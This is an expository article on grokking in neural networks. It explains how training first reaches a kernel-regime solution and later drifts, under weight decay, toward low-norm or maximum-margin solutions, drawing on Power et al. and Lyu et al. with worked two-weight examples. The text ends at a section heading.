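# Early and Late Training Phases in Delayed Generalisation: From the Kernel Solution to the Low-Norm Solution

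## Delayed generalisation and the choice among solutions that fit the data

Grokking, or delayed generalisation, occurs when a neural network's performance on unseen data improves long after the network has fitted its training data. A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training starts from some initial weights, usually random, and changes them in small steps to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a set of training examples. The aim is generalisation, meaning good performance on test examples not used in training. Training and test performance usually improve more or less together. In grokking, the network first answers every training example correctly while its test answers are no better than guesses. It stays in that state for much longer than the fitting took, and then comes to answer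 the test examples correctly too.

Training accuracy stays at its maximum throughout the delay, so a better fit to the training examples cannot explain the late improvement. Many settings of the weights fit the same data. One explanation is that training quickly reaches one of these settings, and a slower process then moves the weights to another, typically one where they are smaller.

### The original observation

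Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described and named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, to complete the tables of binary operations such as addition or division modulo a prime number. Each example was an equation a ∘ b = c. Every element had its own arbitrary symbol, so the network had no access to digits or the order of the numbers and had to infer the operation's structure from the equations alone. They trained the network on a random part of the table and tested generalisation on the remaining equations.

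Their best-known run used division modulo 97. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations, half of which were used for training. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. The model showed very little sign of generalising to the held-out half until about step 100,000, and held-out accuracy took close to a million steps to reach the same level. The held-out loss rose between roughly step 100 and step 100,000, then fell.

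The time to generalise depended strongly on the amount of training data. On the multiplication table of S₅, the group of permutations of five objects, the networks always needed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps to fit the training set. But when they trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one further percentage point raised the median time to reach 99 per cent held-out accuracy by 40 to 50 per cent. With larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy tended to rise together. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorised their training equations but never generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95 per cent of the table.

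Power and colleagues also compared training techniques on S₅. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights towards zero, helped most, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. This is one reason later theory concentrates on the size of the weights. Two details in the paper fit that emphasis less well. Shrinking the weights towards their initial values instead of zero also helped, though somewhat less. And while most of the experiments used a weight decay of 1, the division run described above used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with no weight decay, to show how late generalisation can begin.

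Delayed generalisation does not require transformers or Adam. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, reproduced it with a two-layer network on addition modulo 97. They trained the network on 40 per cent of the addition table, using plain full-batch gradient descent with a weight decay of 10⁻⁴. Training accuracy reached 100 per cent within a million steps, while test accuracy was still near chance. After about ten times as many steps, test accuracy jumped to 100 per cent.

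### Why many solutions fit the same data

A network with weights w maps an input x to an output f(w; x). If the network has a single output, fitting n examples exactly means solving n equations, f(w; xᵢ) = yᵢ, for the weights w. Weights that satisfy every equation are an interpolating solution. An overparameterised network has more weights than equations, so if one interpolating solution exists, there are usually infinitely many.

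Cooper (2018) turned this count into a theorem in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*. With P weights and n examples, where P is greater than n, the weights of lowest loss usually form a surface of dimension P − n. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) requires that the activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies) be smooth and that the loss be the squared error. The data may also need an arbitrarily small adjustment to rule out coincidences. With b outputs per example, the set of weights with zero loss, called the zero-loss set, then has dimension P − bn. This set can be empty, but not when the last hidden layer has more units than there are training examples.

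In classification, even more solutions fit the data. A classifier fits an example when it gives the right answer the highest score. A small enough change to the weights keeps that score the highest, so the weights that classify all the training data correctly fill a region. Power and colleagues trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights, not counting embeddings, on 4,656 equations in the division task.

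Solutions that interpolate the training data can perform very differently on new data. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) constructed an extreme case in linear regression, with far more features than examples, no noise, and a target that depends on only a few features. They fitted the data under a penalty on the size of the coefficients and varied the measure of size through a parameter κ. The training error tends to zero whether κ is below or above 1, but the solution recovers the target exactly when κ is below 1 and predicts no better than a rule that always outputs zero when κ is above 1. The theorem shows that generalisation cannot be judged from the training error alone, but it cannot explain a delay in generalisation because it compares only finished solutions.

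### Gradient flow, weight norm, margin

Which interpolating solution a network ends up with depends on how training moves the weights. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts from w a small multiple η, the learning rate, of the gradient of the training loss F. Most of the theory replaces these steps by their continuous limit as η goes to zero, gradient flow:

dw/dt = −∇F(w)

One unit of time in this equation corresponds to 1/η steps of gradient descent.

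The weight norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the weight vector:

‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_P²)

Weight decay of strength λ adds a term that shrinks every weight in proportion to its size:

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

Gradient flow on the loss F(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² gives the same equation, because λw is the gradient of the added penalty. If the gradient of F were zero, the weights would shrink as e^(−λt). Weight decay therefore takes a time of order 1/λ to change the weights appreciably, which is long when λ is small.

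The minimum-norm solution is the interpolating solution closest to the origin. It solves the problem

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to f(w; xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i.

A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c to the power L:

f(cw; x) = c^L f(w; x)

The model f = w₁w₂x has degree 2, for instance, because doubling both weights quadruples the output. Many standard networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, have the same property. Such a network can express the same classifiers at every weight norm, since rescaling the weights multiplies all the scores by a common factor and does not change the answers. Lyu and colleagues point out that a low norm therefore cannot improve generalisation merely by restricting which classifiers the network can express. The explanation has to come from the path that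 training takes.

For classification with labels yᵢ = ±1, the product yᵢ f(w; xᵢ) is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. The margin is the smallest of these products over the training set:

margin(w) = minᵢ yᵢ f(w; xᵢ)

Scaling up the weights of a homogeneous network that classifies its training data correctly increases its margin, so comparing margins makes sense only at a fixed norm. The maximum-margin solution has the largest margin at a given norm. Minimising the norm while keeping every product of label and output at least 1 is an equivalent problem, which is why papers on the subject treat low-norm solutions in regression and maximum-margin solutions in classification together.

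Both problems are hard for a deep network, because f depends on the weights in a complicated, curved way. Proofs usually establish convergence to a KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker), which satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. For the minimum-norm problem these are the constraints f(w; xᵢ) = yᵢ together with

w = μ₁∇f(w; x₁) + … + μₙ∇f(w; xₙ)

for some numbers μ₁, …, μₙ. In plain words, no small movement along the zero-loss set reduces the norm to first order. A KKT point may still have a larger norm than the best solution elsewhere on the set. A theorem that ends at a KKT point thus proves less than the phrase "training finds the minimum-norm solution" suggests.

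### Explicit regularisation and implicit bias

Weight decay is explicit regularisation, in which whoever trains the network adds a preference for small weights to the equations. Implicit bias is a preference that comes from the starting point, the algorithm or the length of training, rather than from a term in the loss. The standard example is gradient flow on a linear model with squared loss. Without weight decay, it converges to the interpolating solution nearest to its starting point, even though all interpolating solutions have the same loss.

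The literature on grokking blurs this distinction. Lyu and colleagues describe an early-phase and a late-phase implicit bias, but they say the late one, towards low-norm and maximum-margin solutions, is "induced by the small weight decay". Their main theorems require λ to be positive. In this area, the term "late-phase implicit bias" often refers to the effect of a small explicit penalty, so it helps to check for one.

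In classification, training can have a late bias even without weight decay. The usual classification losses are never exactly zero, so the weights keep growing after the network classifies every training example correctly. For homogeneous networks, Lyu and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the direction of the weights then converges to that of a KKT point of the margin problem. With squared loss, the gradient is zero wherever the loss is zero, so gradient flow without weight decay stops there. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, knew of no regression task that shows grokking without weight decay, and they describe the role of weight decay in general as still somewhat debated.

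### A two-weight example

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. The model is ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the task is addition, so the correct weights are (1, 1). The training set consists of a single example, 1 + 1 = 2, and every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits it. The zero-loss set is a straight line in the plane. Training starts from (−1, 1) and follows gradient flow on

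(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²).

Musat's penalty lacks the factor ½ in the definition of weight decay above, so his λ shrinks the weights at rate 2λ.

The calculation becomes simple in terms of the sum s = w₁ + w₂ and the difference d = w₂ − w₁. The two weights obey

dw₁/dt = −2(s − 2) − 2λw₁
dw₂/dt = −2(s − 2) − 2λw₂

Adding these equations gives an equation for s alone, and subtracting them gives one for d alone:

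ds/dt = 8 − (4 + 2λ)s, with solution s(t) = (4/(2 + λ)) · (1 − e^(−(4 + 2λ)t))

dd/dt = −2λd, with solution d(t) = 2e^(−2λt)

The sum settles just below 2 at rate 4 + 2λ, while the difference decays at rate 2λ. For λ = 0.01, these rates are 4.02 and 0.02, so the sum settles about 200 times as fast as the difference decays.

The training error, (s − 2)², depends only on s, while the test error also depends on d. For inputs x₁ and x₂ drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the expected squared error is (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)², which equals ((s − 2)² + d²)/2. Fitting the one training example removes the part that depends on s but barely changes d. The solution for λ = 0.01 is as follows.

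| Time | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Training error | Test error | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 1.41 |
| 1.3 | (0.02, 1.96) | 0.0004 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| 35 | (0.50, 1.49) | 0.0001 | 0.49 | 1.57 |
| 115 | (0.89, 1.10) | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 1.41 |
| limit | (0.995, 0.995) | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 1.41 |

By time 1.3 the model has practically fitted its data, and its weights are near (0, 2), where the test error is exactly 2. The test error falls to 0.02 only at about time 115, nearly ninety times as long. In between, the weights move along the line of interpolating solutions towards (1, 1), the point on that line nearest the origin. In Musat's simulation, likewise, the training loss is very low after about ten steps, but the test loss is low only after a few hundred.

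The norm rises from 1.41 to about 1.96 while the model fits the example, then returns to roughly its initial value. The solution that generalises, (1, 1), has the smallest norm among the weights that fit the data. A small norm alone does not ensure generalisation, since the initial weights had practically the same norm and a test error of 4.

Changing λ changes the slow rate but hardly affects the fast one. The part of the test error due to d, which is d²/2, falls from 2 to 0.02 in a time of 1.15/λ, which is about 115 for λ = 0.01, 11.5 for λ = 0.1 and 5.8 for λ = 0.2, the three values that Musat tried. A larger λ also holds s further below 2, so the training error levels off at a higher value, about 0.0001, 0.009 and 0.033 respectively. With λ = 0, the difference d never decays, the weights stop at (0, 2), and the test error remains 2. Taking λ to zero and then time to infinity therefore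 leads to (0, 2), while taking the limits in the opposite order leads to (1, 1). Boursier and colleagues characterise grokking in general by this disagreement between the two limits.

The delay also depends on the starting point and on the task. If the weights start at (0, 0), their difference is already zero, so they go straight towards (1, 1) and the test error falls together with the training error. If the true rule had been y = 2x₂, which also fits the single training example, the model would have been nearly right at time 1.3, and weight decay would then have raised its test error from almost 0 to 2. The late solution generalises in Musat's example because addition happens to weight both inputs equally.

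Two features of real grokking are missing here. First, the test error declines steadily from the beginning of the slow phase, without the abrupt improvement that Lyu and colleagues saw in modular addition. It looks like a plateau followed by a drop only if time is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Second, the model is linear, so its features, the quantities it combines into an output, remain x₁ and x₂ throughout training.

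The delay itself also occurs in larger linear problems. Musat's example is a case of ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared norm of the weights. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) studies overparameterised ridge regression trained by gradient descent, for any target that the model can represent exactly. It proves that the model fits the training data early but performs poorly on test data, continues to perform poorly long afterwards, and eventually generalises well. It also bounds the length of the delay in terms of the training settings and identifies weight decay as an effective way to adjust it.

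### The two-phase account

The two-phase account extends this picture to networks whose internal features can change. In the early phase, the network fits the training data with features close to those it had at initialisation, so it behaves like a linear model on fixed features (the kernel regime). In the late phase, the weights move towards an interpolating solution of low norm, or a classifier of large margin, and the features change substantially. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for homogeneous networks with large initial weights and small weight decay. In their setting, the norm already shrinks during the early phase while the direction of the weights barely changes, and the features begin to change only once the weights are small enough. Boursier and colleagues keep the initial weights fixed and let the weight decay λ go to zero. They prove that the weights first go where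 they would have gone without weight decay and then, at times of order 1/λ, drift towards lower norm along the zero-loss set, which may be curved. Their theorem does not assume that the features stay fixed in the early phase; they connect it with the kernel regime through the case of large initial weights. It also makes no assumption about the test data, and they note that it does not imply a lower test loss. To connect lower norm with better generalisation, they rely on the observation that the two often go together.

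## The early phase: fitting the data with nearly fixed features

In the early phase, the network behaves like a linear model, in a sense that a Taylor expansion makes exact. Near some reference weights w₀, the output is approximately

f(w; x) ≈ f(w₀; x) + ∇f(w₀; x) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀; x) has one entry for each weight, which is the rate at which the output on x changes with that weight. The right-hand side is linear in w, though usually not in x, so it is a linear model with the gradient's entries as features. These features depend on the input and on w₀ but not on the training labels. Training the linear model changes only their coefficients.

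### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the inner product of two such gradients as a description of how a network learns:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w; x) · ∇f(w; x′)

If the loss is a sum of terms ℓᵢ, one for each training example, gradient flow without weight decay changes the output on any input x at the rate

df(w; x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) · ∂ℓᵢ/∂f(w; xᵢ)

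Each training example xᵢ that the network has not yet fitted therefore moves the output on x in proportion to K(x, xᵢ). If the kernel between a training input and a test input is zero, fitting the training input does not directly affect the output on the test input.

The equation holds for any differentiable network, with K evaluated at the current weights. When K changes during training, the features change too. If K stays constant, the network learns exactly as a linear model on fixed features would. Jacot and colleagues proved that K stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

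### Two kernel predictors

Many coefficient vectors h can fit the training data. In regression, the kernel predictor uses the shortest one:

minimise ½‖h‖² subject to ∇f(w₀; xᵢ) · h = yᵢ for every i.

Gradient flow on the linear model finds this solution if it starts from h = 0. The gradient is always a linear combination of the training examples' feature vectors, so h stays in their span, which contains only one solution that fits the data. That solution's prediction on a new input x is a weighted sum of the kernel values K(x, xᵢ).

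In classification, the corresponding predictor has the largest margin for its length:

minimise ½‖h‖² subject to yᵢ ∇f(w₀; xᵢ) · h ≥ 1 for every i.

This is a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, with K as its kernel.

The phrases "minimum norm" and "maximum margin" apply to both phases, but in the early phase they refer to h, which describes a displacement from the initial weights, and in the late phase they refer to the weights w themselves.

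### Why large initial weights make training lazy

A real network has a kernel that can change, so the linear description needs a reason to hold. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when the network stays close to its linear approximation until training stops. For squared loss they give a sufficient condition, that the following quantity be much smaller than 1:

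κ = ‖f(w₀) − y‖ · ‖∇²f(w₀)‖ / ‖∇f(w₀)‖²

The first factor, d, is how far the outputs must move to fit the data. This requires the weights to move by about d/‖∇f‖. The second derivative ∇²f measures how fast the features change as the weights move, so the features change by about d‖∇²f‖/‖∇f‖. Dividing by ‖∇f‖ gives the relative change, which is κ. Training is lazy if the network can fit its data before its features have changed by an appreciable fraction.

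In a homogeneous network of degree L, multiplying the initial weights by α multiplies the output by α^L, the gradient by α^(L−1) and the second derivative by α^(L−2). The ratio ‖∇²f‖/‖∇f‖² therefore shrinks as α^(−L). If the initial output is zero, the distance to the labels does not depend on α, so κ also shrinks as α^(−L). Large weights make the output so sensitive that a tiny relative change in them is enough to fit the data. If the initial output is not zero, it grows as α^L, and training has to undo it to fit the data. The growth in the distance to the labels then cancels the α^(−L) in the ratio, and a large initialisation does not guarantee laziness.

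Chizat and colleagues conclude that laziness comes more from a choice of scale than from having many weights. Width matters because the usual scaling for very wide networks implicitly sets that scale. Other scalings exist, and *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) points out that some infinitely wide networks are not lazy at all.

Their theorems assume that the scale factor α multiplies the model's output directly and that this output is zero at the start. Over any fixed period of training, the weights then move by an amount of order 1/α, and the outputs differ from those of the linear model by the same order. For an overparameterised model with a strongly convex loss, such as the squared error, both bounds hold for all time, so the network reaches the kernel solution and stays there. A second phase therefore requires something that eventually ends the lazy regime. In the work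 of Lyu and colleagues, this is weight decay.

### The assumptions of the early-phase theorems

Lyu and colleagues start gradient flow from αw̄, where w̄ is a fixed vector, and let α tend to infinity. The network and the training set stay the same as α grows, so the results do not depend on infinite width. They use the exponential loss e^(−yf) for binary classification and the squared loss for regression.

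The first assumption is that the network is homogeneous of some degree L for every input. The proofs also divide by L − 1, so they need L to be greater than 1, which excludes models that are linear in their weights, such as Musat's. Many practical networks are excluded too, because biases, normalisation layers and standard attention generally break homogeneity, as *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) notes. The theorems therefore don't cover the transformers in which Power and colleagues discovered grokking.

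The output must also be twice continuously differentiable in the weights (C² smooth), which excludes ReLU because its slope jumps at zero. The theorems of Lyu and colleagues therefore do not strictly cover the two-layer ReLU network they trained on modular addition. On a poster about the work, they describe smoothness as a simplification and expect the proof to extend to non-smooth networks.

Third, the initial output f(w̄; x) is zero for every x. One can arrange this by setting the last layer to zero, as they did in their experiments on the initialisation scale, or by subtracting the output of an identical copy of the network. They expect the analysis to extend to random initial weights with small outputs.

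The fourth assumption is about the features at w̄, which are the gradients ∇f(w̄; xᵢ). For classification, some linear classifier on these gradients must separate the two classes of training examples. For regression, the gradients must be linearly independent. Independence is the stronger requirement, because it lets a linear model fit any outputs on the training examples, including ones with the correct signs. Both requirements are plausible when the network has many more weights than training examples.

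Finally, the weight decay λ is positive and shrinks as a power of the initialisation scale: λ is of order α^(−p) for some constant p > 0. A result by Pracher and colleagues helps to explain why λ has to go to zero. They show that if the kernel of a homogeneous network stays fixed under squared loss, weight decay prevents an exact fit. Along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue Λ, the fraction of the target that remains unfitted settles at

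Lλ / (Λ + Lλ)

While the weights are large, Λ is so large that this fraction is negligible even for a fixed λ. Once the weights have shrunk to ordinary size, the fraction is of order λ, so the fit stays exact in the limit only if λ tends to zero. The power law also keeps λ large enough that log(1/λ) does not outgrow the powers of α in the proof's error bounds.

### What the theorems prove

Both theorems describe the network at time

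T = (1 − c)(log α)/λ

where c is any constant between 0 and 1. A value of c close to 0 puts T shortly before (log α)/λ, the time around which the network leaves the early phase.

Theorem 3.9 covers regression. As α tends to infinity, the network's output at time T on every input x converges to

∇f(w̄; x) · h*

where h* is the shortest coefficient vector that fits the training data. The network and the kernel predictor therefore agree on test inputs as well as on training inputs.

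Theorem 3.4 is the counterpart for classification. With the exponential loss, the outputs keep growing, so the theorem divides them by a factor Z(α). The rescaled output converges to ∇f(w̄; x) · h*, where h* is now the unit vector with the largest margin, γ, on the kernel features. The printed factor is Z(α) = (1/γ) log(α^c/λ), but the loss bounds in the paper's appendix lead to (1/γ) log(α^(2(L−1)c)/λ). This discrepancy rescales the outputs by a positive constant and doesn't change the classifier.

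The network fits the training data before time T. According to the poster by Lyu and colleagues, the time this takes tends to zero as α grows. For almost all of the early phase, then, the network has already fitted its data and its predictions barely change. The accuracy of these predictions on test data depends on the task, and neither theorem covers it.

### How the proof works

The main step is to separate the shrinkage that weight decay causes from the movement that the data cause. Write the weights as

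w(t) = αe^(−λt) · (w̄ + δ(t))

If the data had no influence, δ would stay at zero. Substituting this expression into gradient flow with weight decay removes the decay term and leaves

dδ/dt = −(e^(λt)/α) · ∇F(w)

so δ records only the effect of the data. While it is small, the weights point almost exactly where they pointed at the start.

Homogeneity now allows the factor αe^(−λt) to come out of the network:

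f(w; x) = (αe^(−λt))^L · f(w̄ + δ; x)

Since f(w̄; x) = 0, the first-order expansion around w̄ has only one term, and

f(w; x) ≈ (αe^(−λt))^L · ∇f(w̄; x) · δ

This is a linear model on the initial gradient features, with coefficients h = (αe^(−λt))^L δ. Fitting regression targets of ordinary size requires h of ordinary size, so δ only has to be about (αe^(−λt))^(−L).

At time T, the shrunken scale αe^(−λT) equals α^c. The output factor is then α^(cL), and the change of direction that fits the data is of order α^(−cL), which vanishes as α grows. In classification, the bound on δ has an additional logarithmic factor because the outputs grow logarithmically. The paper's main text gives the size of δ with the sign of the exponent reversed, making it proportional to (αe^(−λt))^L. A change that large would invalidate the expansion. The appendix defines h as above and proves the bound with the correct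 sign.

The argument that δ stays this small seems circular, because the features remain fixed if δ is small, but the bound on δ assumes fixed features. Lyu and colleagues avoid this problem by considering the first time at which δ exceeds a small constant. Until then, the features are close to the initial ones, which gives a bound on the training loss. In regression, the loss first falls exponentially, at a rate proportional to α^(2(L−1)), and then remains at the low level where the gradient of the training loss balances weight decay. Adding up the resulting gradients over time gives a bound on δ of order (αe^(−λt))^(−L). This bound stays below the constant until time (log α)/λ, give or take a constant multiple of 1/λ, so δ cannot exceed the constant before then.

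The remaining step is to show that the network reaches the particular linear solution in the theorem. In regression, training moves δ almost entirely within the span of the training examples' gradient features. At time T, the part of δ outside this span is at most of order α^(−2cL), while δ itself is of order α^(−cL), so the outside part becomes negligible relative to δ as α grows. As in an ordinary linear model, a solution that fits the data and lies in this span has the smallest norm of all solutions that fit the data.

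The argument for classification bounds the margin from above and below. By the definition of γ, the margin of any coefficient vector h is at most γ‖h‖. Lyu and colleagues show that at time T, log(1/F) is at least about γ‖h‖, where F is the training loss. With the exponential loss, log(1/F) exceeds the smallest margin by at most the logarithm of the number of examples. As h grows, the ratio of the margin to ‖h‖ therefore approaches γ, which only the maximum-margin direction attains.

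### The early phase in a model with two weights

A small example illustrates the sizes involved. The model f = (u² − v²)x is a two-weight version of the "diagonal" networks that Lyu and colleagues use as examples. It is smooth and homogeneous of degree 2, and its output is zero when u = v. Suppose both weights start at α = 100, the single training example is x = 1 with target 1, and λ = 0.001.

For the loss (f − 1)², gradient flow with weight decay gives

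du/dt = −4(f − 1)u − λu
dv/dt = +4(f − 1)v − λv

The data terms cancel in the derivative of uv, so uv = α²e^(−2λt) exactly. This equation and the condition for fitting the example, u² − v² = 1, determine both weights. The last column of the table gives the larger component of δ as a percentage of the corresponding component of w̄ = (1, 1).

| Time | Output factor (αe^(−λt))² | Weights (u, v) | Weight norm | Change of direction |
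|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | (100, 100) | 141 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | (100.0025, 99.9975) | 141 | 0.0025% |
| 2,303 | 100 | (10.025, 9.975) | 14.1 | 0.25% |
| 3,454 | 10 | (3.24, 3.08) | 4.47 | 2.5% |
| 4,605 | 1 | (1.27, 0.79) | 1.50 | 27% |

The model fits its example by time 0.0001, after each weight has moved by 0.0025. Between then and time 3,454, the norm falls by 97 per cent, from 141 to 4.47, while the two weights remain within a few per cent of each other. The example stays fitted because the small difference between the weights grows as their sum shrinks. By time 4,605, which is (log α)/λ, the output factor has dropped to 1, and fitting the example requires a 27 per cent change in direction. The linear approximation is now poor, and the weights are moving towards (1, 0), the minimum-norm solution. Because the model has only one input and one example, its predictions are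 the same in both phases, so it shows how the weights move but not how generalisation changes.

### Why this differs from ordinary lazy training

In ordinary kernel analyses, the weights end up almost where they started. Hu, one of the paper's co-authors, states this condition in the talk *Toward Demystifying Grokking* as a relative change in the weights, ‖w − w₀‖/‖w₀‖, close to zero. With weight decay, by time T the weights have shrunk to a fraction α^(c−1) of their initial length, so the relative change is close to 1. But the direction of the weights stays nearly fixed, and in a homogeneous network that is enough to keep the features the same up to a common factor.

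The kernel changes only in scale. The gradient of a homogeneous network has degree L − 1, so multiplying all the weights by e^(−λt) multiplies every kernel value by e^(−2(L−1)λt). Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with $L_2$ regularization*, had derived the same factor for infinitely wide networks. Their proof relies on a conjecture about such networks that earlier work had proved for polynomial activations. In this infinite-width limit, the kernel never changes shape. The influence of the data fades as the kernel shrinks, and for squared loss and degree greater than 1 the output eventually decays to zero. Lyu and colleagues study networks of fixed, finite width, which leave the kernel regime once their weights are small enough.

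### A falling norm is not a sign of the late phase

The norm falls throughout the early phase, so a falling norm does not by itself show that the late phase has begun. For example, in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the norm declined steadily between memorisation and the onset of generalisation, and the median run had 42 per cent of its norm left at the end of that interval. This decline could occur in a network moving towards a low-norm solution with new features, or in one merely shrinking along its initial direction.

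In the classification setting of Lyu and colleagues, the kernel regime lasts until the norm falls to about (log(1/λ))^(1/L), so the theory predicts a change at a particular norm. Two experimental papers report something similar. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that the norm decayed rapidly from initialisation in all six configurations tested, with grokking near the bottom of the decay. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), networks trained with a weight decay of 3 grokked at norms of 48.9, 48.7 and 49.1 for learning rates spanning a factor of ten. However, the norm in this second set of experiments first rose while the network memorised its data. These networks therefore did not start in the regime that the theorems describe, the limit of large α, where fitting the data barely changes the norm.

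A more direct test is to compare the shape of the kernel at two times, for example through

1 − ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ · ‖K₂‖)

where K₁ and K₂ are the kernel matrices at those times and ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ is the sum of the products of their entries. This distance ignores a common scale factor, so it would stay near zero in the early phase of Lyu and colleagues even as the norm collapsed. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites earlier measurements by Zheng and colleagues in which it changed appreciably before grokking began. The paper's own experiments also show the network's internal representations developing before the onset of generalisation. These results do not contradict the theorems, which concern the limit of very large initial weights, but they count against assuming that every network on a grokking plateau still has its initial features.

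## The switch to low-norm and maximum-margin solutions

The early phase ends when fitting the data requires a large change in the direction of the weights. In regression this change, the δ of the previous section, is of order (αe^(−λt))^(−L), so it reaches order 1 when the scale αe^(−λt) has fallen to 1:

αe^(−λt) = 1, so t = (log α)/λ

The logarithm appears because weight decay shrinks the weights exponentially. Halving λ doubles the time, and making the initial weights ten times as large adds (log 10)/λ. For λ = 0.0001, the formula gives about 23,000 time units for α = 10 and about 46,000 for α = 100. At a learning rate of 0.002, where one time unit is 500 steps, these times are about 11.5 million and 23 million steps.

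In classification, the kernel regime can end somewhat earlier, because the outputs have to grow to order log(1/λ) and this requires a larger δ. Lyu and colleagues prove that the regime lasts at least until

t = (log α)/λ − (log log(1/λ))/(Lλ),

give or take a constant multiple of 1/λ. The correction grows much more slowly than log α, so it is negligible in the limit of large α. At realistic values it is not. For λ = 0.0001 and L = 2 it amounts to about 11,000 time units, nearly half of the 23,000 that the main term gives for α = 10.

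### The two late-phase theorems

Theorem 3.10 of Lyu and colleagues covers regression. Take any sequence of initialisation scales α₁, α₂, … that tends to infinity, with λ shrinking as a power of α, and any constant c > 0. Then for each αₖ there is a time tₖ with

(log αₖ)/λ ≤ tₖ ≤ (1 + c)(log αₖ)/λ

such that the weights at these times stay bounded and every limit point of them is a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem. A limit point is a vector that some subsequence approaches. There may be several, so the theorem allows different values of α to lead to different KKT points.

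Theorem 3.5 is the corresponding result for classification with the exponential loss. The norm at the switch grows slowly as λ shrinks, so the theorem concerns only the direction w/‖w‖. Every limit point of this direction lies along a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem, which is to minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ f(w; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for all i.

*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) defines the weights of a homogeneous network as *lying along* a KKT point if dividing them by the L-th root of their margin gives a KKT point. This rescaling makes the smallest product of label and output exactly 1.

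Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, give the KKT conditions for this problem. For a smooth network, there must be numbers μᵢ ≥ 0 such that

w = Σᵢ μᵢ yᵢ ∇f(w; xᵢ) and μᵢ (yᵢ f(w; xᵢ) − 1) = 0 for every i.

Under the second condition, only the examples with the smallest margin can contribute to the sum, like the support vectors of a linear classifier. Homogeneity guarantees that every global optimum satisfies both conditions, but a point that satisfies both is not necessarily a global optimum, as discussed below.

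### From a small gradient to the KKT conditions

The proofs show that the gradient of the regularised loss, F_λ(w) = F(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², must become very small at some point in the window, and that the KKT conditions hold approximately when it does. They do not track the weights through the switch.

For regression, let F be the mean squared error over n examples. Its gradient is a combination of the gradients of the training outputs, so dividing ∇F_λ by λ gives

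w − Σᵢ μᵢ ∇f(w; xᵢ) = ∇F_λ(w)/λ, with μᵢ = 2(yᵢ − f(w; xᵢ))/(nλ)

The left-hand side is the amount by which w violates the KKT condition for the minimum-norm problem. The multipliers μᵢ are the remaining training errors divided by nλ/2. For example, in the two-weight model f = (u² − v²)x from the previous section, weight decay leaves an error of λ/4 at the final solution, which is close to (1, 0), so μ = ½. The gradient of the output at (1, 0) is (2, 0), and multiplying it by μ gives (1, 0), as the condition requires.

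Because of the division by λ, the gradient must be small compared with λ itself. Around time (log α)/λ, the weights have ordinary size and the training loss is of order λ², so F_λ is of order λ. Gradient flow lowers F_λ at the rate ‖∇F_λ‖², and F_λ cannot fall below zero. The integral of ‖∇F_λ‖² over the rest of training is therefore at most of order λ. The window lasts for c(log α)/λ, so the average of ‖∇F_λ‖² over it is at most of order λ²/(c log α). At some moment in the window, then, the gradient is at most of order

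λ/√(c log α)

and the violation of the KKT condition is at most of order 1/√(c log α), which tends to zero as α grows.

The printed proof of Theorem 3.10 lets λ tend to zero without first dividing by λ, which leaves only 0 = 0 and does not constrain w. Dividing by λ first repairs most of the argument, but the multipliers must also stay bounded. They do if the gradients of the training outputs are linearly independent at the limit point. The theorem assumes independence only at w̄, so strictly it needs this additional condition.

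The proof for classification does include the division, and homogeneity keeps the multipliers bounded there. The gradient of the exponential loss weights each example by e^(−yf). From the end of the kernel regime onward, the norm stays of order (log(1/λ))^(1/L), so a fixed difference in margin at unit norm becomes a difference of order log(1/λ) in the exponent. Examples whose margin is larger than the smallest therefore drop out of the sum as λ tends to zero, which gives the second KKT condition.

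These bounds shrink slowly as λ decreases. In classification, the violation relative to the norm is at most an unknown constant times 1/√(log(1/λ)), which is 0.33 for λ = 0.0001. Reducing this factor to 0.1 would require a λ below 10⁻⁴³. Since these are upper bounds, actual training can approach a KKT point much faster, as it does in the two-weight model.

### What "sharp" means

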